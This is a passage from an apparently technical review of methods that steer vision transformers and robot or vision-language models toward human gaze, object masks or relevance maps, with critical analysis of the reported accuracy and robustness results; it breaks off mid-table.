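Fel and colleagues report that the harmonized ViT had 4% better top-1 accuracy than the ordinary one. If the human maps caused the improvement, attending to the right regions improves recognition.

But the training recipe could also be responsible. Fel and colleagues trained the harmonized models for 90 passes through the data using mixup, which blends pairs of training pictures, and label smoothing, which discourages extreme confidence. When they trained a ResNet50 and a VGG16 with this recipe but without the human maps, the models only matched their published accuracy. They report no such test for the ViT. The ordinary models in the comparison of 84 networks used their makers' published weights, so the harmonized ViT and its baseline probably differed in recipe as well as in the use of human maps.

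A ViT's accuracy can depend heavily on how it is trained. *Optimizing Relevance Maps of Vision Transformers Improves Robustness* (Chefer, Schwartz and Wolf, 2022) lists ImageNet accuracies of 80.8%, 81.5% and 84.4% for base-size ViTs from three training procedures. None of these procedures used human maps, yet the 3.6-point spread is almost as large as the harmonizer's gain.

The evidence from the CNNs is better. ResNet50 and VGG16 also became more accurate with the harmonizer, and Fel and colleagues had ruled out the training recipe as the cause for these two models. EfficientNetB0 became much more aligned with people but only slightly more accurate. The ResNet50 result also counts against Knights's view that ViTs are uniquely suited to this kind of training.

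Even in the CNNs, the extra loss term might have helped just by smoothing the gradients. To separate the possible causes, one would train the ViT three times with the same recipe: without the alignment term, with shuffled importance maps, and with the correct maps.

### Relevance-map tuning

Chefer and colleagues briefly fine-tune a trained ViT to rely less on the background and more on the whole object. They use 50 epochs on 1,500 ImageNet training images, three from each of 500 classes.

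Their relevance map resembles attention rollout, except that it takes the gradient of the class score into account. In each layer, the method multiplies every attention weight in the matrix A by the gradient of the class score with respect to that weight, ∇A. It sets negative products to zero and averages over the heads:

Ā = mean over heads of (∇A ⊙ A)⁺

Here ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. The method then combines the layers with the update R ← R + Ā · R, where R starts as the identity matrix. It takes the map from the class token's row of R. An attention weight of .6 on the grass contributes nothing to Ā if its gradient is 0, while a weight of .2 on the dog with a gradient of 2 contributes .4.

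The target is an object mask, S, which is 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere. It doesn't come from human gaze or from people's judgments of which parts matter, so this method tests the effect of supervising relevance but not of making a model more human. Chefer and colleagues used masks drawn by people in one version and masks found automatically by TokenCut, a method based on a self-supervised ViT, in the other. The loss has three terms:

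- The background loss is the mean squared value of the relevance map outside the object, which training pushes toward 0.
- The foreground loss is the mean squared difference between the relevance map and 1 inside the object.
- The confidence loss is the cross-entropy between the model's output and its own top prediction, −log p, where p is the probability of that class. It falls from .36 to .11 if p rises from .7 to .9.

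With the paper's weights, the total is

L = 0.8 · (2 · L_background + 0.3 · L_foreground) + 0.2 · L_confidence

Chefer and colleagues weight the background loss at 1.6, the foreground loss at 0.24 and the confidence loss at 0.2. They give the foreground loss a low weight because they found reliance on background to be the more common problem, and because they didn't want to force equal relevance onto every part of an object.

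The confidence loss serves the same purpose as Knights's distillation loss but is much less strict. It encourages the model to stay confident in its top class and doesn't constrain the rest of the output. The target is whatever class the model currently predicts, so if tuning changes a prediction, the loss starts to reinforce the new one. The loss doesn't use correct labels, so it also reinforces wrong predictions.

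### Accuracy before and after

Chefer and colleagues tuned seven ViTs of various sizes. The table gives top-1 accuracy for ViT-B with hand-drawn masks, then the average change in percentage points across all seven models. ImageNet-v2 is a new collection of photographs in the style of ImageNet, ImageNet-R contains art and sculpture, and ImageNet-Sketch contains sketches.

| Test set | ViT-B before | ViT-B after | Average change, hand-drawn masks | Average change, automatic masks |
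|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 81.5 | 80.3 | −0.8 | −0.5 |
| ImageNet-v2 | 71.1 | 70.0 | −0.3 | −0.1 |
| ImageNet-A | 16.0 | 24.1 | +5.8 | +6.1 |
| ObjectNet | 35.1 | 42.2 | +5.0 | +5.0 |
| ImageNet-R | 33.8 | 36.3 | +2.7 | +2.8 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 35.4 | 36.2 | +0.9 | +1.1 |

The gains on ImageNet-A and ObjectNet are large for 1,500 training images. Knights saw no detectable change on ObjectNet, though that experiment used more than six times as many images. The gains were about as large for other classes as for the 500 used in tuning, so the models probably hadn't just learned more about particular objects. Automatic masks worked as well as hand-drawn ones, so the method does not need human annotation.

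The small loss on ImageNet results partly from how Chefer and colleagues chose the learning rate. As a rule of thumb, they used the highest rate at which validation accuracy fell by no more than 2 to 3%. A lower rate would presumably have reduced accuracy less and produced smaller gains elsewhere.

### Is the lost accuracy a lost shortcut?

Chefer and colleagues attribute the drop in ImageNet accuracy to the model no longer relying on shortcuts. ImageNet's training and test photographs come from similar sources, so a background that appears with an object in one usually appears with it in the other. If golf balls mostly lie on grass, a model that treats grass as evidence for "golf ball" will do well on the test, but it will also call a lemon on grass a golf ball. Tuning corrected that error, as well as one in which the model had labeled a bus in snow a snowplow. A model that stops using the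 grass gets the lemon right but may miss a golf ball that is hard to see, like the hidden dog in the earlier example.

The best evidence for this comes from an experiment in which Chefer and colleagues removed one part of the loss at a time:

| ViT-B | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 81.5 | 16.0 | 35.1 |
| All three losses | 80.3 | 24.1 | 42.2 |
| Without the background loss | 81.5 | 19.1 | 39.7 |
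| Without the foreground loss | 80.2 | 24.1 | 41.8 |
| Without the confidence loss | 77.8 | 17.9 | 37.6 |
| Correct labels instead of the model's predictions | 81.7 | 21.5 | 40.3 |

Removing the background loss, which penalises reliance on background, restores the original ImageNet accuracy but removes more than half of the gain on ImageNet-A. This term therefore causes the drop in ImageNet accuracy and much of the gain elsewhere, as the shortcut explanation predicts. Gains were also smaller on art and sketches, which often have plain backgrounds.

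But some background information is useful. A small, blurred animal photographed in the sea is more likely to be a sea lion than a porcupine, and a model that ignores the water loses that clue. Chefer and colleagues found that the effect of tuning varied considerably between classes, and suggest that some objects depend more on their context than others. They also show photographs where tuning turned a correct answer into a wrong but understandable one, though these examples are too few to show how common such cases are.

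The last row of the table shows that a model can become more robust without losing accuracy on ImageNet. With correct labels, ViT-B scored slightly higher than the original model on ImageNet and 5.5 points higher on ImageNet-A. The confidence loss raised the ImageNet-A score more but lowered accuracy on ImageNet by 1.2 points.

In the table, training without an additional loss term to preserve the output lowered ViT-B's accuracy by 3.7 points but raised that of DeiT-B, another base-size ViT, from 80.8% to 81.0%. Chefer and colleagues write that accuracy "plummets" without this term, which is too strong even for ViT-B's substantial drop. The need for the term seems to depend on how the model was originally trained.

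### Later work with object parts and medical images

A mask of the whole object gives a bird's back the same weight as its beak. *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning* (Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein, 2026) kept the 1,500-image procedure but replaced the object masks with masks of distinguishing features. A language model lists these features for each class, such as "long beak" and "wings" for a bird, and a second model finds them in each image. The list can include useful surroundings, such as water for a duck. The paper also used a different relevance map, which traces the class score back through the feed-forward sublayers as well as the attention.

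In a direct comparison on ViT-B, tuning with part masks raised ImageNet accuracy from 81.53% to 82.57%, while tuning with whole-object masks lowered it to 80.25%. ImageNet-A accuracy rose from 16.09% to 26.05% with part masks and to 24.12% with whole-object masks. If these numbers are right, much of the ImageNet loss in the earlier work came from a crude target that penalised useful context, and supervising relevance needn't reduce accuracy.

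The paper's tables are inconsistent, though. The main results put the same ViT-B at 80.41% before tuning and 81.35% after, and they give its ObjectNet score after tuning as 54.28%, while the mask comparison gives 42.29%. The main results also show four models within about 0.2 points of each other on ImageNet-A, which is odd when their ImageNet accuracies range from 81% to 87%. Both tables show the same direction of effect on ImageNet, but the exact size of the gains is doubtful.

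*Learning from the Right Regions* (2026) applies the idea to medical images, training four models so that their Grad-CAM maps move into regions annotators had marked. It also varies the weight of the explanation loss from 0.1 to 1, whereas Knights used a single setting. The maps moved into the marked regions in all four models, even at low weights, while classification changed little over most of the range. Two summary measures of classification improved for three of the models and fell slightly for the fourth, ViT-B/32, a ViT with larger patches. At the highest weight, that model also produced noticeably more false positives.

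## Can human-like looking be built into what the model is allowed to see?

Designers can hide part of the picture from a model instead of penalising it for attending to the wrong places. Several models of this kind classify about as well as ordinary ones while processing only some of the patches. Hiding a region can also prove that the region had no effect on the answer, which an attention map can't do. But most of the designs below include a step that invalidates this proof. EVA, the design compared with human fixations in the most detail, matches them about as well as a dot in the middle of the picture does.

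### What hiding a patch proves

*Eye-gaze-guided Vision Transformer for Rectifying Shortcut Learning* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) cites a pneumonia detector that did very well on X-rays from one group of hospitals and much worse on X-rays from others. It had learned to recognise a metal token in the corner of the scans that identified the hospital. An attention map showing little weight on the corner wouldn't rule out this shortcut, because a small weight can carry decisive information and other patches may have absorbed the corner's content in an earlier layer. Removing the corner patches before the first layer would rule it out, because nothing in the corner could then affect the output.

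Hiding patches from the model guarantees only that it doesn't use those patches to produce its answer. If 49 of 196 patches stay visible, the answer may depend on all 49 or on just one, and the map of visible patches is the same either way.

A hidden patch gives the classifier no content, but it can still affect the answer if the program that chooses the visible patches has seen the whole image. Suppose the program scores every patch of an X-ray and passes on only the highest-scoring one. A patch of lung scores .5 and a corner patch scores .4, so the classifier receives the lung patch. If a brighter marker in the corner raised that patch's score to .6, the classifier would receive the corner patch instead, and the diagnosis could change. The layout of the visible patches can also reveal information. If the patches are chosen by where radiologists look, and radiologists look at fewer places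 once they have found a lesion, a model could learn to diagnose partly from the pattern of visible patches.

### Masks that let the hidden patches back in

For their eye-gaze-guided ViT, Ma and colleagues blur a radiologist's fixations on a medical image into a heat map and shrink it to the ViT's 14 by 14 grid. They keep the 49 patches with the highest values and set the other 147 to zero. A variant keeps a single 7 by 7 block around the peak.

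Radiologists' gaze is expensive to collect, so the same group used predicted gaze instead in *Rectify ViT Shortcut Learning by Visual Saliency* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2022). Their saliency-guided ViT (SGT) uses a network trained on SALICON to predict where people would look, and keeps the 49, 64 or 81 patches with the highest predicted saliency. For medical images, they first fine-tuned the saliency network on radiologists' gaze.

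Both models undo much of the masking just before the last layer. Ma and colleagues worried about losing useful background, so they use a residual connection to add back the original embeddings of all 196 patches. In a 12-layer ViT, the hidden patches skip the first eleven layers, but the class token can attend to all of them in the twelfth. If it spread its attention evenly over all 197 tokens, 75% would go to the 147 patches hidden by a mask that keeps 49. Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2024) kept the residual connection in the journal version of the SGT paper.

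With the connection in place, the metal token could influence the diagnosis again. Its patch skips eleven layers, so the model has less opportunity to analyse it, but an unusual brightness might be enough to influence the result. The only remaining guarantee is that hidden patches had no effect on the first eleven layers.

SGT also trains without the mask about half the time, because human gaze can mislead a classifier. In photographs of scenes, people often look at other people rather than at the features that identify the place.

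The table gives accuracy for ordinary ViTs of three sizes, then for SGT.

| Dataset | Small | Base | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| INbreast (mammograms) | 91.6 → 94.0 | 90.4 → 91.6 | 90.4 → 92.8 |
| SIIM-ACR (chest X-rays) | 83.2 → 86.0 | 85.2 → 86.8 | 86.8 → 85.6 |
| FIGRIM (scenes) | 95.1 → 94.8 | 95.0 → 95.3 | 95.6 → 95.1 |
| CAT2000 (20 kinds of picture) | 85.5 → 86.9 | 86.3 → 87.4 | 87.9 → 89.3 |

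Accuracy rose in nine of the twelve comparisons and never fell by more than 1.2 points. The INbreast gains are less reliable than they look, though. All six accuracies in that row are multiples of 1/83, which suggests a test set of 83 images, so the small model's gain of 2.4 points would mean only two more mammograms classified correctly.

Ma and colleagues also tested the small model with a randomly placed mask, which lowered its score by about 1 point on INbreast and 1.9 on FIGRIM compared with no mask. Such small losses would be expected if the hidden patches still supplied information through the last layer, although scenes may also be easy to recognise from a few patches. On FIGRIM, the model scored 95.1% without a mask, 95.6% with a mask based on real gaze, and slightly below 95.1% with one based on predicted saliency.

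Ma and colleagues counted shortcuts by judging whether the region highlighted by Grad-CAM was related to the image's category. By this measure, shortcuts became less common in all twelve comparisons but remained in 14% to 49% of images. They were judging how sensible the map looked, so the results can't confirm that the model had stopped using the background.

### Choosing patches inside each block

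*Foveation-Guided Dynamic Token Selection for Robust and Efficient Vision Transformers* (Akkaya, Jeeveswaran and colleagues, 2026) presents the Foveated Dynamic Transformer (FDT), a ViT in which each block makes its own selection of patch tokens to process. Small convolutional filters first mix every token with its neighbours at increasing distances, loosely imitating the blur around the fovea. A single linear layer then selects or skips each token. The selected tokens go through self-attention and the feed-forward sublayer, while the rest pass unchanged to the next block.

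Left to itself, the selector tends to choose everything, so the training loss includes a budget term:

L_budget = average over blocks of (share of tokens chosen − β)²

Here β is the target share. With β = 0.5, a block that chooses 70% of its tokens adds .04 to the average.

A patch that one of FDT's blocks skips can still affect the model's output. The filters have already mixed some of the patch's content into neighbouring tokens, and a later block may select it. A map of FDT's selections therefore shows where the model used its computation, but not which parts of the picture it ignored.

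Akkaya and colleagues compared FDT with DeiT-S, a small ordinary ViT, on ImageNet100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Computation is given in billions of multiply-accumulate operations per image, and the other figures are accuracies.

| Model | Tokens chosen | Computation | Ordinary images | Adversarial attacks | Damaged images | Colour shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-S | 100% | 4.60 | 80.9 | 26.3 | 56.0 | 53.5 |
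| FDT, full budget | 100% | 4.63 | 84.5 | 32.5 | 62.9 | 62.4 |
| FDT, 50% budget | 56% | 3.01 | 81.9 | 33.3 | 57.8 | 56.5 |
| FDT, 30% budget | 37% | 2.36 | 80.0 | 40.1 | 54.5 | 51.4 |
| FDT, 20% budget | 29% | 2.09 | 75.4 | 45.9 | 48.2 | 44.8 |

For the colour-shortcut test, they tinted the training images with a different colour for each class and then tested the models on untinted ones.

In the paper's main result, FDT at a 50% budget beats DeiT-S by a point with about 35% less computation. But the version that skips no patches is more accurate still, so the gain in accuracy comes from the filters. Compared with that version, selecting patches lowers accuracy by 2.6 points at the 50% budget and 9.1 points at the 20% budget.

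Selection also makes FDT less robust in two of the three tests. Accuracy on damaged images and on the colour shortcut falls with each successive budget in the table, while accuracy under adversarial attack rises from 32.5% to 45.9%. Fewer patches may give an attacker less input to exploit. Yes-or-no selections can also make remaining weaknesses harder for gradient-based attacks to find, so I'd want to see attacks designed specifically for FDT before calling it robust.

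Akkaya and colleagues acknowledge that reducing the number of operations doesn't necessarily make a model faster, because rearranging the tokens also takes time. They use example pictures to illustrate the resemblance to human eye movements, but their main results don't include a score for agreement with human gaze.

### Taking fixations from an attention map

Dallain, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *A Saccade-inspired Approach to Image Classification using Vision Transformer Attention Maps*, keep the hidden patches out of every layer of the classifier. They first run the whole photograph through a ViT trained with DINO, the self-supervised method whose best heads resembled human gaze in the experiment by Yamamoto and colleagues. They then map the class token's attention in the last layer, using the highest value across heads for each patch. The map's peak becomes the centre of a square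 "fovea" of 3 by 3 or 5 by 5 patches. They blank out that square on the map and find the next peak, repeating this until they have ten fixations. A second pass through the model classifies the photograph from the chosen patches alone.

The classifier in the second pass receives nothing from hidden patches, but the first pass processes the whole image, so hidden patches can still affect which patches the classifier receives.

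On ImageNet, this procedure recovered most of the full-image accuracy with less than half of the pixels, but matching it took nearly all of them. Attention-guided fixations gave much higher accuracy than random ones, especially early in the sequence, although they usually revealed less of the picture. If an image counts as correct whenever the model got it right after at least one of the ten fixations, accuracy is higher than on full images. But this gives the model ten attempts at each image, and in practice nobody would know which attempt to trust.

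The comparison most relevant to human alignment was between DINO and UNISAL, a network trained to predict where people look. UNISAL predicts human gaze better than DINO's attention does, but classification was about 5% more accurate with DINO's fixations, so the more human-like fixations were less useful to the classifier. DINO had some advantages, since it was trained on ImageNet pictures and its fixations revealed more of each image. But DINO's fixations also gave better results than UNISAL's when a ResNet-50 classified a single small crop, so their usefulness isn't limited to DINO's own classifier.

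Two passes take more computation than one, and Dallain and colleagues don't present the method as a way to save it. Attention maps from a shrunken image of 64 patches guided the fixations almost as well, which suggests that the first pass could use much less computation.

*Emulating Human-like Adaptive Vision for Efficient and Flexible Machine Visual Perception* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that glances at the whole scene and then examines selected regions until it has seen enough. Because of the initial glance, no region is completely hidden. The paper reports that, with no loss of accuracy, the model needed 4 to 8 times less computation on seven standard benchmarks and 28 times less for recognising road signs, which fill little of a large street photograph.

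### One glimpse at a time

*EVA* (Pan, Yonekura and Kuniyoshi, 2026) never gives its classifier a view of the whole image. The model uses hard attention, which selects some regions and discards the rest, whereas a ViT's soft attention only weights them. Instead of a ViT, it uses a small CNN to process each glimpse and a two-level recurrent network to combine them. The lower level picks the next location, and the upper level classifies the object.

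On CIFAR-10, a set of 32 by 32 pixel images in ten classes, EVA takes 12 glimpses. Each consists of a sharp 8 by 8 crop and a coarser view of the surrounding 16 by 16 pixels. The model draws the next location at random from a bell curve centered on a point it computes, and the curve widens when the model's recent prediction errors differ from their longer-term average. A gate controls how much each new glimpse changes the upper level. EVA learns from class labels alone. Its training combines the usual classification loss with a reward for each sequence of glimpses, which is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if not.

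EVA chooses each location using only earlier glimpses and chance, so a pixel outside every crop is guaranteed to have had no effect on the answer or on where the model looked. But the images are so small that few pixels fall outside every crop. Ignoring edge effects, twelve randomly placed crops would cover about 54% of the picture sharply and 97% at least coarsely.

That may be why EVA stays fairly accurate with random glimpses. Pan and colleagues changed only the trained model's fixations. Accuracy was 79.8% with EVA's own fixations, 70.5% with random ones, 57.6% with every glimpse in the centre and 19.6% with every glimpse in one corner. Shuffling the order of EVA's own fixations gave 71.3%, hardly better than random fixations. Pan and colleagues take this as evidence that the order is meaningful, but it could also mean that the network performs poorly on any sequence unlike those it was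 trained on.

EVA scores 79.8% on CIFAR-10, compared with 78.0% for a ResNet-18 and 68.2% for a small ViT. These are weak baselines, since a ResNet-18 usually reaches well over 90% with a standard training recipe. EVA also needs about four times the ResNet-18's computation because it runs its CNN twelve times. On 100 classes of ImageNet, EVA with a pretrained MobileNet scored 71.9% by looking selectively, while the same MobileNet scored 80.4% on the full image with about a quarter of the computation.

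### Does EVA look where people look?

Pan and colleagues measured human alignment by comparing EVA's scanpaths, the ordered lists of its fixations, with those of people who had looked at enlarged CIFAR-10 images. Two of their four measures, dynamic time warping (DTW) and ScanMatch, compare sequences of fixations, and the other two, NSS and AUC, compare locations. DTW lines up two scanpaths in order and adds up the distances between them, so a lower score means a closer match.

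Centre bias affects all four, as the same group showed in *Debiasing Central Fixation Confounds Reveals a Peripheral "Sweet Spot" for Human-like Scanpaths* (Pan, Yonekura and Kuniyoshi, 2026). They scored a "policy" that fixates the centre of the picture twelve times in a row, and it beat every trained model they list on DTW and NSS. In response, they proposed the Gaze Consistency Score (GCS). It rescales each measure so that staring at a corner scores 0 and a human scanpath compared with itself scores 1. It then subtracts the centre dot's score, averages the four results and adds a bonus for human-like movement:

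GCS = average of (model − centre dot) + 0.1 · S

S ranges from 0 to 1 and compares overall statistics, such as total path length and average jump size. These statistics are averaged over the whole test, so a model can get the bonus without looking at the right thing in any particular picture.

EVA has a GCS of .064. The last column of the next table is not in either paper. It removes the movement bonus by recalculating the first term from the published scores and the centre and corner values in the earlier paper.

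| Model | Accuracy | DTW | ScanMatch | NSS | AUC | GCS | GCS without the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre dot | – | 702 | .300 | 1.145 | .652 | – | 0 |
| Gazeformer (trained on human gaze) | – | 669 | .346 | .757 | .689 | .068 | .020 |
| EVA | 79.8% | 856 | .316 | .481 | .692 | .064 | −.020 |
| EVA with pretrained MobileNet | 76.1% | 825 | .322 | .786 | .701 | .080 | .003 |
| EVA without gate or variance control | 70.0% | 1,020 | .253 | .264 | .663 | −.023 | −.081 |
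| DRAM (2014 glimpse model), with periphery | 62.2% | 837 | .302 | .665 | .679 | .044 | −.021 |
| RAM (2014 glimpse model), no periphery | 62.3% | 1,177 | .241 | .228 | .654 | −.041 | −.110 |

Without the bonus, EVA scores slightly below the centre dot, and the MobileNet version scores about the same as the dot. So EVA's eye movements resemble people's in general character, but its fixations match human ones no better than a dot that never moves. The calculation assumes that both papers used the same reference values. The published scores support this assumption for all but one of the models, whose scores imply a bonus slightly above the maximum of 0.1.

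EVA matches people's fixations better than RAM does, but only about as well as DRAM, an equally old glimpse model, when DRAM has peripheral vision. DRAM scores better on DTW and NSS, and EVA on ScanMatch and AUC. Without the bonus, their scores are practically equal. EVA's clear advantage is its accuracy, which is almost 18 points higher than DRAM's. On COCO-Search18, a dataset of people searching photographs for an object, the MobileNet version beat the other models trained without gaze on three of the four measures. Pan and colleagues give no centre-dot score for that test.

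They describe the relation between accuracy and human-like scanpaths as an "alignment tax", in which better features make a model less human-like. The evidence for this is mixed. Adding the gate and the variance control to the plain version raised accuracy by almost 10 points and GCS from −.023 to .064. Removing the CNN from the full model lowered accuracy by 17 points and GCS slightly, to .057. The MobileNet version does fit the idea, since it was 3.6 points less accurate than EVA and had a higher GCS.

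The earlier paper gives somewhat better support. Pan and colleagues trained a simpler glimpse model with 12 sizes of fovea, with and without peripheral vision. The most accurate setting, an 8-pixel fovea with no periphery, had 65.3% accuracy and a GCS of .006. The highest GCS, .029, came from the same fovea with a moderate periphery, at 58.5% accuracy. But a 12-pixel fovea with no periphery had almost the same GCS, .026, and 61.3% accuracy. The main comparison used a single random seed, so a difference of .003 is weak evidence of which setting is more human-like. Even at the best setting, the model's gaze path averaged 190 pixels, compared with 430 for people.

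## When does training on human gaze help a practical task, and when does it hurt?

Training on human gaze has raised scores in driving, video description and robot control when gaze only mildly influenced training alongside the task's own training signal. Giving gaze too much weight made robots fail more often, and a model required to account for every human fixation lost about eight percentage points of accuracy.

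Most of these studies recorded gaze while people did the task, whereas SALICON's viewers had no task. They also trained the models on correct answers, so gaze could change how well a model did the task. In Knights's experiment, the distillation loss largely prevented gaze from changing the model's performance.

### Drivers about to turn

Koorathota and colleagues fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained ViT to predict, from a single video frame, whether a driver was about to turn left or right. Their virtual-reality data came from ten people driving through a simulated city in fog, with about 4,000 frames for training and 1,200 for testing. They also used recordings from real roads, with only 472 frames for training and 146 for testing. Half of each test set had poor visibility (599 virtual-reality frames in thick fog and 73 real-road frames with low contrast).

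Each training frame came with a map of where the driver had looked around that time. The fixation-attention intersection (FAX) loss compares this map with the attention of every head in every layer:

I = average over heads and layers of Σᵢ aᵢ · fᵢ

L_FAX = (1 − λ) · L_BCE + λ / sigmoid(I)

Here aᵢ is the attention on patch *i*, fᵢ is the fixation map's value there, and L_BCE is the usual two-class classification loss. The term 1 / sigmoid(I) equals 1 + e⁻ᴵ, so it falls from 2 towards 1 as the overlap I grows.

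This loss rewards overlap with the fixation map, and attention can overlap more by concentrating on the most-fixated patch than by matching the map. If fixations are split .7, .2 and .1 over three patches, attention with the same split has an overlap of .54, while attention placed entirely on the first patch has an overlap of .70. The KL divergence that Knights used would be zero for the matching map and large for the concentrated one.

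The table gives accuracy averaged over ten training runs, each with a different split of the data.

| Test frames | Ordinary ViT | ViT trained with gaze | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real roads, poor visibility | 68.8 | 76.6 | +7.8 |
| Real roads, good visibility | 64.1 | 71.2 | +7.1 |
| Virtual city, thick fog | 69.8 | 74.7 | +4.9 |
| Virtual city, light fog | 60.5 | 61.3 | +0.8 |

Koorathota and colleagues conclude that gaze helps particularly when the scene is hard to see. The virtual-city results fit this, but on real roads the gain was almost the same in good and poor visibility.

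One failed run of the ordinary ViT may also have exaggerated the virtual-city gains. Over both levels of fog, its ten runs averaged 65.1% accuracy (standard deviation 5.1) and an F1 score of .61 (standard deviation .20). (F1 is zero for a model that never predicts the class being scored.) These figures almost exactly match what we'd see if nine runs averaged 66.8% accuracy and the tenth gave the same answer for every frame. Leaving out such a run would cut the overall gain from 2.8 points to about 1, and the gain in thick fog to less than 3. The thick-fog gain is probably still real, since it was significant (p = 0.002) in a test that uses only the ranking of the runs, so one bad run has little effect on the result.

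The result on real roads depends heavily on λ:

| λ | 0 (no gaze) | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real roads | 66.4 | 63.2 | 67.5 | 64.7 | 73.9 | 46.4 |
| Virtual city | 65.1 | 66.2 | 67.9 | 67.4 | 65.8 | 49.7 |

At λ = 1 the classification loss disappears, so the model never learns the task and scores about as well as guessing. On real roads, only λ = 0.8 gave a clear gain, and two of the smaller values gave lower accuracy than training without gaze. Koorathota and colleagues appear to have picked the best λ by its test accuracy, which favours settings that did well by chance. The 7.5-point gain is also equivalent to only about 11 of the 146 test frames.

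Koorathota and colleagues achieved about half of this gain without gaze by cutting the ViT to its first five layers, which gave 70.0% on real roads. Adding the gaze loss to this smaller model made no difference. The full ViT may have been overfitting its 472 training frames, in which case anything that limited it could have helped.

In the virtual city, the fixation maps contained some information about the correct label. A simple rule that predicted a turn towards the side where the driver had looked more was right 71.2% of the time in thick fog, where gaze training helped most, and 58.4% of the time in light fog.

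That can't explain the gain on real roads, where the same rule was right only 50.5% of the time. A ViT that saw only the area around the driver's fixations did about as well, at 51.2%. The regions drivers looked at apparently didn't contain enough information to predict the turn, yet rewarding attention to them raised accuracy. Since drivers mostly looked near the middle of the frame, replacing their fixation maps with a fixed map of the centre might have worked as well. Koorathota and colleagues didn't test a centre map or shuffled fixation maps in the loss.

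### Looking before acting

People usually look at an object before they reach for it, so gaze could help a model predict what someone will do next. Pani and Yang (2025) tested this in *Gaze-VLM*, using clips with eye-tracking data from Ego4D, a collection of first-person videos. They trained five vision-language models, which take images and text as input and produce text. In one task, the models used five seconds of video to describe what would happen in the next two. In the other, they described what was happening in a three-second clip.

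The loss adds a gaze term to the usual loss for generating text:

L = L_text + λ · Σₜ KL(Aₜ ‖ Hₜ)

Aₜ is the model's attention over the patches of frame *t*, and Hₜ is the wearer's gaze map. The map combines about 200 milliseconds of gaze and leaves out points that have since been hidden from view. The KL divergence in this direction penalizes the model most for attending to places where the wearer didn't look.

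Gaze training raised the scores of all five models, which measure how close in meaning a description is to a reference written by GPT-4V, with a maximum of 1. The gains ranged from .089 to .105 for predicting the next two seconds and from .049 to .069 for describing the current activity. OpenFlamingo's prediction score rose from .653 to .751. The share of the model's ten most attended patches that fell within the human gaze map rose from 42% to 68%.

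Pani and Yang had to add an extra attention block to each model to apply the gaze term. With the block but with λ set to 0, OpenFlamingo scored only .632 on prediction, so the block doesn't account for the gain. The gaze-trained models also did better on a second set of first-person videos without further training. But the main results include no test with shuffled gaze or a centre map, and a head-mounted camera tends to keep what the wearer looks at near the middle of the picture.

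Human evaluators also flagged invented content in 28 of 200 descriptions from the gaze-trained model, compared with 41 of 200 from the ordinary one. This reduction is useful if it holds up, but it could be due to chance (p is about 0.09, treating the two sets as independent).

### Robots and the source of the gaze

Robot control allows a better test of whether human gaze itself causes the gain. A vision-language-action model takes camera images and an instruction such as "pick up the cup", and outputs the robot's movements. In *Gaze-Regularized Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation*, Pani and Yang (2026) trained such a model so that the attention in its final vision-language layer moved closer to gaze maps from a network that predicts where people would look. On four sets of simulated tasks, the average success rate rose from 82.0% to 90.8%.

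Pani, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *GazeAct*, then recorded real gaze. Twenty people operated a robot by remote control while watching its camera feed on a screen with an eye tracker, giving 12,000 demonstrations of 40 tasks. The training loss was

L = L_action + λ · KL(G ‖ S)

where G is the gaze map and S is the attention that the instruction gives to each image patch. Here the largest penalty is for ignoring places where the operator looked. The robot needs no gaze data once training is over.

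On 18 real-world tasks, with 100 attempts per task, average success rose from 48.1% to 58.6%. It rose on every task, by between 3 and 25 points. On six of these tasks, Pani and colleagues also replaced the recorded gaze with other targets:

| Target for the model's attention | Average success |
|---|---|
| None | 59.5% |
| Equal weight on every patch | 49.5% |
| Centre of the image | 55.5% |
| Predicted gaze | 67.2% |
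| Recorded gaze | 73.5% |

This is the best evidence here that the content of the gaze maps matters. Equal weights and centre maps both lowered success, so the gain can't come from centre bias or from just adding an attention loss. Predicted gaze gave just over half of the gain from recorded gaze. Recorded gaze did better by 6.3 points, a larger difference than chance would usually produce over 600 attempts for each target (p is about 0.02). That calculation accounts for variation between attempts but not between training runs.

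Still, the comparison doesn't show that the robot benefits from anything specifically human. Operators mostly look at the object they are about to grasp or the place where they will put it, so outlines of the cup and the plate might be equally good targets, as automatic object masks were for relevance-map tuning. Testing such outlines would show whether gaze adds anything beyond the location of the right objects.

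Some of the recorded-gaze targets were also centre maps rather than human gaze. The operator saw one camera view at a time, but the model used three, so Pani and colleagues calculated where each gaze point would fall in the other views and used a centre map when the calculation failed. In a check of five tasks, the calculation failed for 29% of targets in the right wrist camera's view and 21% in the left's. Centre maps lowered success when used alone, so these substitutes may have reduced the gain.

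### A second group's test of the attention loss

Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Gaze Prompts*, got weaker results when they tried the attention loss on their own robot. They replaced the predicted gaze with recorded gaze and trained a separate model on 200 demonstrations for each of six tasks. Average success rose from 26.3% (79 of 300 attempts) to 33.3% (100 of 300), a difference that could be due to chance (p is about 0.06). Success rose on four tasks but fell on the two longest, from 42% to 20% on folding a towel and from 16% to 8% on clearing a table.

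Zhou and colleagues tested the attention loss as a baseline for their own method, and they kept its original weight when they switched to recorded gaze. A different weight might have worked better, but their result shows that the loss can hurt performance on some tasks even when the gaze is real and comes from the person doing the task.

Their own method draws a crosshair on the robot's camera image at the point where the operator was looking. After training, a small network predicts where to put the crosshair. This raised average success to 56.0%, and no task got worse.

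An experiment with a rolling ball helps explain why gaze is useful. Zhou and colleagues trained the robot to catch the ball with different kinds of crosshair:

| Position of the crosshair | Success in 50 attempts |
|---|---|
| Predicted human gaze | 52% |
| Where the ball would be about half a second later | 38% |
| Where the ball was at that moment | 12% |
| Random | 10% |
| No crosshair | 14% |

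Marking the ball's future position helped, but marking its current position didn't, even though that marker was almost always on the ball. With so few attempts, the difference in results between human gaze and the calculated future position could be chance, so much of the benefit of gaze on this task may come from showing where the action will happen next. A fixation map of a still photograph doesn't contain this kind of information.

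### How strong should the gaze term be?

Both robot studies with several weights found that a weak gaze term worked best. The table gives average success.

| λ | 0 (no gaze) | 0.001 | 0.01 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
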